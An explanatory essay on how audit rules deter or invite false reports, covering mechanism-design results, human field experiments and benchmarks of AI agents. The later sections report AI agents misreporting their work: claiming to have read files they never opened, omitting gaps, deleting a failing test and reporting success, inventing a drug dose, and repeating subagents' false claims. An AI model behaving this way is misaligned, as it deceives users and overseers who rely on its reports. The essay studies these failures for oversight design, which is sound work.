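Agents that reviewed three-quarters of the files are honest in every row. In the second row, the company checks only the boldest claim, so agents that lie make the claim below it instead. In the third row, the company follows the rule with a target of 0.95, just under the honest payment of 1. In the fourth row, it tolerates some lying in return for fewer checks. In simulations by Das and colleagues, this could be the better choice when most agents really were of the highest type, because letting everyone claim that type cost less than keeping the others honest.

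If a decision is yes or no, every accepted claim earns the same payment, so the rule gives them all the same audit rate. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) had already found a simple optimal policy for such decisions. Good policies are harder to find when applicants compete for a limited number of awards.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, derive a rule of the same form for a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest some of them. The teacher gives everyone at least a minimum grade and never checks claims at or below it. With a minimum of 0.5 and a grade of zero for cheats, the teacher checks half of the students who claim 1 and a third of those who claim 0.75. Raising the minimum reduces the number of retests but gives weak students more generous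 grades. With the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test, retesting 20 per cent of students keeps the average excess below 5 per cent of the grade.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

An audit policy can leave agents with several stable ways to behave, and Das and colleagues plan for the worst of them. In their two-type example, half the agents are of low type and half are of high type. An agent receives 1 for a low report and 2 for a high report, and the penalty for a false high report is 4. The principal gains 3 from an honest low agent, 4 from an honest high agent and nothing from a low agent that claims to be high. Each audit costs 1.

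Low agents stop lying when 2 − 4p is below 1, so the audit rate on high reports must exceed one quarter.

| Audit rate on high reports | Behaviour of low agents | Principal's net gain per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | All lie | 0.24 |
| 25% | Indifferent | 0.25 in the worst case |
| 26% | All tell the truth | 1.87 |

As the rate falls towards one quarter, the gain approaches 1.875, but at exactly one quarter it may drop to 0.25. No policy is exactly optimal here because of this drop.

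Das and colleagues prove that a committed principal that pays for each audit gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates to the mix of reports. With such an *adaptive* policy, the principal can threaten to check everyone if the mix looks wrong, which rules out some bad outcomes. But each agent responds only to the audit rates it faces, so fixed rates can produce any behaviour that an adaptive policy can.

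The proof assumes that no single agent can noticeably change the mix of reports, which is reasonable for thousands of benefit claims but not for a company with five agents. It also assumes that the penalty rises no faster than the payment in percentage terms, so a report that pays twice as much can carry at most twice the penalty. Finally, the principal must know the true mix of types, although Das and colleagues provide a learning algorithm for a principal that doesn't know the mix and sets fixed rates repeatedly.

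### How checking bold claims can reward silence

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a case where the same kind of targeting backfires. A language model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input, or *factor*, influenced its answer. In a maths problem, the factors are the numbers given. A verifier checks a factor by changing it, usually three times, and counting how often the answer changes. The factor's true influence, Δ, is the probability that a change to it alters the answer.

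The model loses the square of the difference between its rating and the measured influence, but only for factors that the verifier checks. Even an honest rating loses something, because the measurement varies by chance. With n changes per factor, the expected loss from a check is

(rating − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n.

The second term is the noise. For Δ = 0.5 and n = 3, it is 0.083.

If the verifier picks factors without looking at the ratings, the model cannot affect how often it loses score to noise, so its best rating is Δ. But suppose the verifier has few checks and makes each factor's chance of being checked proportional to its claimed importance. A factor rated zero is then never checked and brings no loss. A factor with a positive rating may be checked, and noise means that a check lowers the model's score on average even if the rating is accurate. The exception is when Δ is exactly 0 or 1,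 where there is no noise and an honest rating does as well as a rating of zero, but no better. Since no report can score above zero, the model can do no better than to rate every factor at zero.

In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had done badly on maths questions in a job interview and that John had done well, and it answered that John was good at maths. Changing the candidates' identities changed the answer, but the model had rated identity at zero, so an audit in proportion to its ratings would never have checked that factor.

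### Why a bonus rewards inflation

The verifier could try to encourage disclosure by paying a bonus, B, for each reported factor that it checks. For a factor with no influence, the expected payoff becomes

chance of a check × (B − rating²).

This is positive for any rating between zero and √B, so the model gains by rating irrelevant factors as if they had mattered. If the verifier makes one check, B = 0.25 and the other ratings add up to 1, the model's best rating for a factor with no influence is about 0.27.

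Zhang and colleagues used influences measured from 4,000 language-model answers to calculate the best reports for a simulated agent that maximises its expected score.

| Audit rule | Rated truthfully | Suppressed to zero | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to claimed importance | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
| Proportional, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| Independent of the report | 100% | 0% | 0% |

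The 63.1 per cent of factors in the first row are probably the ones with no influence, whose true rating is zero, since the same share is inflated under the bonus. If so, proportional auditing led the agent to hide essentially every factor that mattered. Commercial language models also switched between suppression and honesty when Zhang and colleagues showed them the expected payoffs.

### How large must the random floor be?

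Zhang and colleagues propose an *audit floor*, in which the verifier assigns a share of the checks without regard to the report. The rest can still go to the factors the model marks as important. The total number of checks stays the same.

Suppose there are two factors, each with Δ = 0.5, and the verifier has one check. An honest model always faces that check and loses 0.083 on average. A model that rates both factors at zero faces only the random share, α, but each check costs it 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. Honesty is better when

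0.333α > 0.083,

which requires a floor above 25 per cent. With ten changes per factor instead of three, the measurements are less noisy and a floor of just over 9 per cent is enough.

In the simulations, a 10 per cent floor restored truthful ratings for about 98 per cent of factors. The result was almost identical under two other scoring rules, so it does not depend on squaring the errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem behind the floor compares honesty only with complete silence, but they found that honesty also beat the partial distortions they tried when the floor was at least 10 per cent.

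That is not true in every case. Changing the second factor's influence to 1 removes its noise. With a 10 per cent floor, honest ratings then lose 0.029 on average, while hiding only the first factor loses 0.017. The floor must exceed 18 per cent before honest ratings do better than hiding the first factor. Even with a floor of 20 per cent, the model does slightly better by rating the first factor at about 0.45 instead of 0.5, because the lower rating attracts fewer checks. A floor can therefore deter large omissions without making perfect accuracy the best choice.

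### Why targeting deters lies in one model and honesty in the other

In the model of Das and colleagues, a higher claim earns more if nobody checks it, and checks never harm honest agents. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, all unchecked claims earn the same score, and checks are noisy, so they can harm honest agents. A higher claim in that model raises the risk of a check and brings no benefit to offset it.

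Both cases fit one condition. Let G be the extra payment for a high report over a low one and P the penalty. As before, a check flags a false report with probability s and a true one with probability f. If the company checks only high reports, it must keep the audit rate p between two limits:

G/(sP) < p < G/(fP).

If high reports are checked less often than the lower limit, agents that did less work overstate it, and if they are checked more often than the upper limit, agents that did all the work understate it to avoid false alarms. With perfect checks, f is zero, so there is no upper limit. When G is zero, no agent has a reason to overstate, and any checking of high reports encourages understatement if it can produce false alarms.

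A company should check fewer success claims when it raises the reward for admitting failure. Suppose P = 4, s = 1 and f = 0.1. If success pays 2 and an admission pays 1, the company must check more than 25 per cent of success claims, and no audit rate is too high. If it raises the payment for an admission to 1.9, it must check more than 2.5 per cent but less than 25 per cent. An audit rate of 30 per cent, which worked before, would now lead honest agents to hide their successes.

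Targeting can work even with noisy checks if the payments compensate for them. Meir and colleagues propose checking a student who claims a score of x with probability x. An unchecked student receives x + 0.25, and a checked student receives twice the retest score minus 0.75. A student whose expected retest score is t can therefore expect a grade of

0.25 + 2tx − x²,

which is highest when x = t. A student with t = 0.8 expects 0.89 from an honest claim and 0.88 from claiming either 0.7 or 0.9. However, if students' abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the teacher must retest half of them and gives grades that are 0.083 too high on average. A student who does badly in the retest can even receive a negative grade.

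Agents may also welcome checks. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019), students grade each other's work as good or bad, and a student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks the grade and agrees with it. In the paper's example, 80 per cent of the work is good, so a lazy student could call everything good and usually be right. To discourage this, the assistant checks "bad" grades more often, about 29 per cent of the time compared with 10 per cent for "good" ones, which makes an accurate "bad" grade worth more. With three students grading each piece, the assistant has to look at 18 per cent of the work, compared with 50 per cent if all grades were checked at the same rate.

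### Dividing 20 checks among 100 reports

Suppose the company receives 100 briefs and can check 20. Sixty agents completed the review and 40 did not. An agent earns 2 for claiming a full review and 1 for admitting an incomplete one, and the penalty for a false report is 4. If we assume for now that checks are perfect, the company must check more than 25 per cent of the claims of a full review to deter false ones.

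It first checks some briefs drawn at random from all 100, then uses its remaining checks on other briefs that claim a full review. The last column shows how many agents can lie before the audit rate on full-review claims falls to 25 per cent.

| Random checks | Targeted checks | Audit rate on full-review claims, if all are honest | Audit rate on admissions | False claims at which deterrence fails |
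|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20% | 20% | Lying always pays |
| 10 | 10 | 26.7% | 10% | 7 |
| 5 | 15 | 30% | 5% | 15 |
| 0 | 20 | 33.3% | 0% | 20 |

Five random and 15 targeted checks are a reasonable compromise. Each report that claims a full review has a 5 per cent chance of a random check and a further 25 per cent chance of a targeted one. This discourages honest agents from starting to overstate their work and leaves some chance of finding mistakes in reports that admit to less than a full review.

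However, it may not make dishonest agents honest. If all 100 agents claim a full review, the company can check only 20 per cent of the claims, and agents gain by lying. Das and colleagues prove that no allocation of the 20 checks removes this second equilibrium. The company would need more than 25 checks or a penalty above 5. With the smaller penalty, the outcome may depend on how the agents behave at the start.

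Imperfect checks require larger penalties. Suppose a check exposes 60 per cent of false reports, including false admissions, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of true ones. With the same 5–15 split, the penalty must exceed 5.7 to sustain honest reporting and 8.7 to rule out the outcome in which everyone lies. The random checks now also discourage agents from understating their work. An agent that completed the review but denies it has a 3 per cent chance of exposure (5 × 0.6). If it reports the full review, it has the same chance of a false alarm (30 × 0.1). Understating therefore doesn't reduce its expected penalty, and it would lose the higher payment.

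The company can also use the random checks to measure how often briefs are wrong, but five checks reveal little about one batch. If ten of the 100 briefs are false, the random checks have a 42 per cent chance of including at least one. If only two are false, the chance is 10 per cent. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) finds the same weakness in partial audits of AI-generated text, which are least informative when there are a few errors among many true claims. The company should therefore combine the results of many batches. With two false briefs in every batch, the random checks from 20 batches have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one.

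Random checks also work only if reports contain claims that can be tested. If a brief says only that the review "went well", the company could check it and still not expose an overstatement. Bańka and Chudziak address this with a "cost of silence" for proposals that contain no auditable claims. The company could do the same by paying for a full review only when the brief lists the files the agent opened.

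## Do audits reduce overstatement by people and firms?

People generally make fewer false reports when checks become more likely, but some stay honest without checks and others keep overstating when a check is certain. Researchers found both patterns in four field experiments on workers and taxpayers. The theory predicts that overstating stops being worthwhile once the probability of exposure, ps, exceeds (V − h)/(V + L). Each experiment changed at least one term in this condition, but none measured them all.

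### Fundraisers who could invent pledges

*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) studied call-centre employees who phoned people to ask for donations. The employees earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could gain by recording refusals as pledges. To catch this, the company called back some of the supposed donors. The incentives closely resemble those in the file review.

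The experiment varied the call-back rate that employees saw. The company kept checking claims for its own records, but changed how many of the false ones it told employees about. If it had halved the call-backs themselves, it would have found about half as many false claims even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Because the visible rate was separate from the actual one, the researchers could count false claims even when employees had little reason to fear exposure.

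Economists often assume that employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. A significant fraction of the callers behaved this way, making more false claims when visible checks became rarer, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the change.

The deterrence condition can allow for such differences. Let d be a caller's personal dislike of lying, measured in the same units as pay. A false claim then pays only when

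ps < (V − h − d)/(V + L).

Suppose a pledge earns 1, a refusal earns nothing and the penalty is 2. A caller with no dislike of lying (d = 0) will make false claims if the probability of exposure is below 33 per cent. The threshold falls to 20 per cent with d = 0.4 and 10 per cent with d = 0.7, and a caller with d = 1 never lies. If the company cuts the visible probability of exposure from 15 to 5 per cent, only the caller with d = 0.7 starts lying. Those with d = 0 and d = 0.4 were already lying, and the caller with d = 1 stays honest.

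An employee who doesn't respond to a change in monitoring is therefore not necessarily honest, and may not have noticed it. But Nagin and colleagues found that employees who thought the company was generally unfair or uncaring towards them were more likely to exploit weaker checks. This suggests that goodwill towards an employer can partly substitute for audits, although the experiment did not assign these opinions at random. Some employees who cheat may think badly of the employer because it helps them justify cheating.

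A group of people with different thresholds should respond gradually to more checks, because each increase deters only those whose threshold it passes. Olken (2007) points out in *Monitoring Corruption* that the call-centre data also contained substantial evidence of diminishing returns to monitoring. Most of the benefit comes from the checks that deter the easily deterred, while further checks cost as much but change fewer people's behaviour.

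Honest callers reduced the total number of false claims in this experiment, unlike the honest taxpayers in the inspection game of Graetz and colleagues. The tax agency in that game audits less when more taxpayers are honest, whereas the experimenters set the visible rate of call-backs themselves.

### Taxpayers whose employers also report

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

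The letters led people to declare more self-reported income, and Kleven and colleagues found a larger effect when the letter gave a higher probability of an audit. People the authority had audited the year before also declared more, apparently because the audit had raised their estimate of the risk. Both results support the deterrence condition, since the tax rules and penalties were the same for everyone and only the expected probability of a check had changed.

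The audits also revealed a much larger difference, between income that only the taxpayer reports and income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the tax authority. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, taxpayers hid 37 per cent of the income that nobody else reported, but only 0.3 per cent of the income that a third party reported. Third parties reported about 95 per cent of all income. These figures imply that people hid roughly 2 per cent of their total income, and that almost nine-tenths of the hidden amount came from the 5 per cent that nobody else reported.

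Third-party reports make income easier to check. A computer can compare every tax return with the employer's figure, so p and s are both close to 1 and even a small penalty is enough to deter misreporting. Checking a self-employed person's cash sales takes an auditor's time, and the auditor may still miss some of them. If so, 37 per cent is an underestimate. The letters and earlier audits had no significant effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct.

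The authority did not randomly assign people to different kinds of income, and someone who dislikes rules might choose self-employment. But a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to attribute to character alone. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the researchers' conclusion that low evasion in rich countries owes more to third-party information than to moral reluctance to cheat.

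In the file review, the tool records serve the same purpose as the employer's report. Both work because the agent making the claim doesn't write them.

### Road builders who knew an audit was coming

An audit that is sure to happen would stop most overstatement if exposure depended only on how often checks happen. Olken tested the effect of guaranteed audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. The national audit agency normally audited about 4 per cent of such projects. Before construction began, a randomly chosen group of villages learned that they would certainly be audited and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting. The agency then audited one village in each subdistrict early to show that the threat was real.

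Olken measured overstatement independently of these audits. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears during construction. A village's missing expenditure was the difference between what it reported spending and the estimated cost of its road.

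In villages with the usual 4 per cent audit rate, 27.7 per cent of spending on the main items was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages certain to be audited. In other versions of the analysis, the reduction ranged from 4.8 to 9.1 percentage points, and the smallest estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Nearly all the missing money came from inflated quantities rather than inflated prices, which an auditor could more easily check against market prices.

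The villages' accounts had to add up to the full grant, so the villages could not respond to audits by admitting a shortfall. The gap appears to have narrowed because they spent more on the roads, although Olken could not estimate this increase precisely. In the earlier model, this corresponds to h being close to zero, with more checking leading to more work instead of more admissions.

Much was still missing when p was 1 because the sensitivity s and the penalty L both stayed low. The auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts or purchases without proper tenders. These might embarrass an official but seldom proved theft, and prosecutions were rare. With the same payoffs as in the fundraising example (V = 1, h = 0 and L = 2), an audit that was certain to happen would fail to deter an official if it had less than a 33 per cent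 chance of proving the theft. Olken estimated that making audits certain would reduce the missing share to about 6 per cent in villages whose head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose.

### Gains that moved out of the auditors' sight

The auditors inspected the accounts and the road, but not who got the paid jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became about 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project, and relatives of the project's head about 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since 30 per cent of households surveyed had a member with a paid job on the road. Officials seem to have made up for part of what they could no longer steal by giving jobs to relatives.

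Another explanation is that officials facing an audit hired relatives because they trusted them to be reliable workers. If so, they should also have hired more people with many social ties in the village, since such people have a reputation to protect. Olken found no significant increase in such hiring, and found that officials' relatives were more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He regards this as only suggestive evidence of favouritism. The shift towards hiring relatives did not cancel the benefit of the audits, each of which cost about $335 and reduced the amount officials took from materials and wages by about $468.

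Villagers' own checks had a similarly narrow effect. In some villages, Olken's team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, and missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the analysis. Missing materials did not fall, although materials made up a much larger part of the budget than wages. Workers had a personal interest in receiving their wages, but no particular person lost out when a road contained too little gravel.

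*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) used the same experiment and found that participation by villagers substantially reduced missing spending where there was no special audit, but that this effect disappeared where there was one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when a credible auditor is already doing it. If so, the formula for combining independent checks would overstate the benefit of having both audits and villager participation, because it assumes that adding one check doesn't change the sensitivity of the other.

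### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

The Danish and Indonesian checks relied on people who gained little from a false result. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client, so V − h was large. The regulator could ban dishonest auditors, but it rarely checked their work, so p was near zero and the penalty L was a weak deterrent. Many factories paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them.

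Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a reform on 473 factories over two years. For a random half of them, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements.
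- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The engineers also repeated readings at some factories outside the reform to compare the two systems. The table shows the share of airborne particle readings that were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| System | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
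|---|---|---|
| Usual | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as above the particle limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Across all pollutants, the reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at factories under the reformed system, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

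Duflo and colleagues made all four changes together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but its timing was not random. The bonus also seems too small to explain the auditors' honesty alone. The least accurate auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate 52,500, a difference of 17,500. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, so an auditor who cared only about that year's fee would have done better to invent the readings. Fear of losing later work or being banned probably provided the rest of the incentive, and some auditors may have preferred to do the job properly once someone paid for it.

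More truthful reports also led the factories to cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, almost entirely at the dirtiest sites. The regulator usually reserved closures and power cuts for emissions far above the limit, so a factory slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

### What carries over to other optimising agents

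Several of these results don't depend on human psychology. Records that the agent cannot alter make checks easier and more sensitive, whether the agent is a person or an AI system. Any agent that gains from several activities may shift towards the ones that nobody audits. A company that introduces checks should therefore measure some things it does not reward, as Olken did when he asked who got the jobs.

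The Gujarat results apply wherever the checker is also an agent. If a company pays a reviewer, human or AI, according to how many briefs it approves, the reviewer has a reason to approve false ones. A fixed payment removes that reason but doesn't motivate careful checking, so someone also has to repeat a sample of the reviews. This sample can be much smaller than the full set. At Gujarat's 20 per cent rate, a company that reviews 50 briefs would repeat ten reviews.

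People judge how likely a check is from letters, warnings and experience, so the visible rate of checks matters. A model in training adjusts to the rewards it receives, so an announcement that never affects those rewards may not deter it unless it has learned to respond to such warnings. Shame at a village meeting, the risk of losing an election and goodwill towards a fair employer are more clearly human motives. A developer would have to train something equivalent into a model, and could not assume that a dislike of lying would survive if false reports kept earning reward.

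Employees also differ in how likely exposure must be to deter them from overstating, whereas a company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose these thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent among 100 employees. Cutting the probability of exposure from 10 to 5 per cent then leads 25 more of them to overstate. If 100 copies of a model all have a threshold of 8 per cent, the same cut could lead every copy to overstate. Differences between tasks would make the change less abrupt, but the gradual response of a human workforce is still a poor guide to how far a company can safely reduce its checks on models.

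## How often do AI agents overstate what they did?

Measured rates of overstatement by AI agents range from 0.1 per cent of coding sessions to 80 per cent of unfinished file reviews. These figures are compatible because researchers counted different things and studied agents on different tasks. The highest comes from OverclaimBench, a test suite Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026.

### Twelve models and five file reviews

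Each OverclaimBench scenario asks an agent to review a set of files and write a one-page brief. Three scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The fourth asks the agent to vet 240 mathematical proofs, and the fifth asks it to turn a software team's 519 planning documents into a brief for the team's next round of work. The prompts don't pressure the agent to lie, and they ask it to report how it scoped its review.

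Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario. The eight proprietary models used their usual command-line tools, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download, used Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. Every scenario fits within the proprietary models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so those models did not leave files unread for lack of room.

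A program measured coverage by searching the tool output each agent received. A file counted as *touched* if the agent, or a subagent it delegated work to, received at least one line found in no other file. This rule is lenient, since one search result can be enough, yet agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 per cent of runs. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent read less than half of the lines.

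A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then classified the reports from these 774 incomplete runs, using each agent's brief and the coverage measurements but not the full record of the run. It classed 19.6 per cent of the reports as admissions and 52.8 per cent as overclaims, which falsely stated that the agent had read everything. The remaining 27.5 per cent were *omissions*, which neither disclosed the gap nor explicitly claimed full coverage. Smyth and colleagues call both overclaims and omissions "misleading". Together, these two categories made up 80.4 per cent of incomplete runs.

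The last three columns show shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Overclaims | Omissions | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
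| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Overstatement by omission is subtler. GPT-5.6-terra wrote, accurately, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but left out that it had not opened 85 of them. Compiling a file does not show its contents to the agent.

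To test the judge's consistency, Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each incomplete run. All eight agreed in 91.1 per cent of cases. Most disagreements were over whether a run was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the 80.4 per cent figure. The judge could still make the same error every time, but it did not determine which files counted as touched.

### Defects that agents missed

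Each scenario also contains one to four planted defects. In the infrastructure review, for example, an alarm for a fraud-detection system has its automatic response switched off. Before the main runs, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and that it stopped reporting the defect once they repaired it.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
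|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Omission | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 58.2% |
| Admission | 76.8% |

Agents that overclaimed were about 1.8 times as likely to miss a defect as agents that touched every file, probably mainly because they had not read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 per cent when they had not. The rates also mix easy and hard scenarios. Admissions, for instance, were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. But when an agent admits a gap, the company at least knows about it.

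An agent can touch a file without checking it. In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single defective proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. OverclaimBench would count such a file as touched, so its headline rates leave out this kind of overstatement.

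### Does delegation make reports more honest?

Smyth and colleagues then ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times. They required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews, out of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
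| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

They conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. However, a company that received all 600 briefs would get a third fewer misleading ones with delegation, 183 instead of 276. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose because admissions of a gap fell by a larger proportion, from 66 to 12. Delegation may have completed many of the reviews in which an agent would otherwise have admitted a gap.

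A lead agent may also repeat a subagent's false claim without checking it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged this behaviour in Claude Opus 5. The lead agent's brief could match everything its subagents reported and still be false. It makes little difference to the company which agent introduced the error.

### What happens in ordinary use?

Three studies measured overstatement in real coding sessions, and each drew at least partly on SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 sessions for the research organisation Transluce, using a language model to look for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. In one example, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to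 a new format, then said it had converted the tests. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning but listed only successes in its summary.

Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use. Severe overselling occurred in about 86 of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (1.8 per cent) and about four of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work (0.1 per cent). The two groups may differ in their users, tasks and models, so the comparison does not show why Transluce's rate was lower.

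Yang and colleagues used a much broader definition. They called a claim "unfaithful" if the records contradicted it or did not support it, but not merely because the agent had run no test. One report, for example, described a list with "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. The researchers drew a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each. Of 435 reports about work, 162 (37.2 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

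Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions from SWE-chat and a second public source. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The agent misreported its own work in 22.6 per cent of these episodes, or about 3,640. One session can contain several episodes, so at most 18 per cent of sessions contained such an episode. The method misses any false report that the developer did not notice or challenge.

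Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes, while episodes of every kind became rarer per user message. False reports can become less frequent even as their share grows. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages and the share rose from 20 to 25 per cent, false reports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

Part of the growth may also come from command-line sessions becoming more common during the period. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.7 per cent of episodes in command-line tools, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and 20.4 per cent in code editors. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either.

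### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports | All reviews | 54.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with an unfaithful claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | Episodes where a developer objected | 22.6% |
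| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate self-reporting | All sessions | At most 18% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues found a rate about 20 times as high as Zhang did, although both used SWE-chat. Most of the gap probably comes from Zhang's severity rule. Describing a "Load more" button as infinite scroll is a false claim, but few people would call it flagrant or consequential. The units of measurement cannot explain the gap, because a session may contain several reports, so counting whole sessions, as Zhang did, should produce a higher rate than checking one report from each.

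Some of the errors that Yang and colleagues counted were not overstatements, such as an incorrect explanation of how a tool works. They separately classified 339 claims from cases where the agent admitted a mistake after the user challenged it, and 69.3 per cent overstated the work's success. The rate also depends on whether one counts reports or individual claims. Their results for automatic detection imply that only about a fifth of the claims with a clear verdict were unfaithful.

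OverclaimBench differs mainly in its tasks. The share of all reviews that mislead is

share left incomplete × share of incomplete reviews that mislead,

or 0.679 × 0.804 = 54.6 per cent. If agents left only 5 per cent of ordinary tasks incomplete and reported on them in the same way, about 4 per cent of reports would be misleading. A company should therefore not expect 80 per cent of all its briefs to mislead. But if it asks agents to review 500 documents at a time, it should not rely on the 1.8 per cent figure either.

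### Tasks that agents cannot complete

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each of which deliberately included an obstacle that prevented the agent from doing what the user asked. An agent that guessed or used another source did not count as deceptive if it disclosed this. The table shows how often agents did not disclose the problem, averaged across models.

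| Obstacle | Problem not disclosed |
|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | 62.5% |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is available | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% |
| The file to download does not exist | 58.4% |

The third row counts only agents that used the similar file without saying so. The last figure is an average calculated from the individual models' results, because the paper's printed average of 60.7 per cent does not match them.

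In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a medicine and logged "Dose found: None", then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. When the file they had to download did not exist, agents invented one in about 45 per cent of cases and gave no hint that they had done so.

No agent could succeed honestly, so these rates are comparable to OverclaimBench's 80.4 per cent for incomplete reviews, not its 54.6 per cent for all reviews. These rates also vary greatly by task. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the file to download did not exist, but failed to disclose it in 75 per cent of tasks where the file lacked the answer. GPT-5 was also the judge, and all 11 models are now old.

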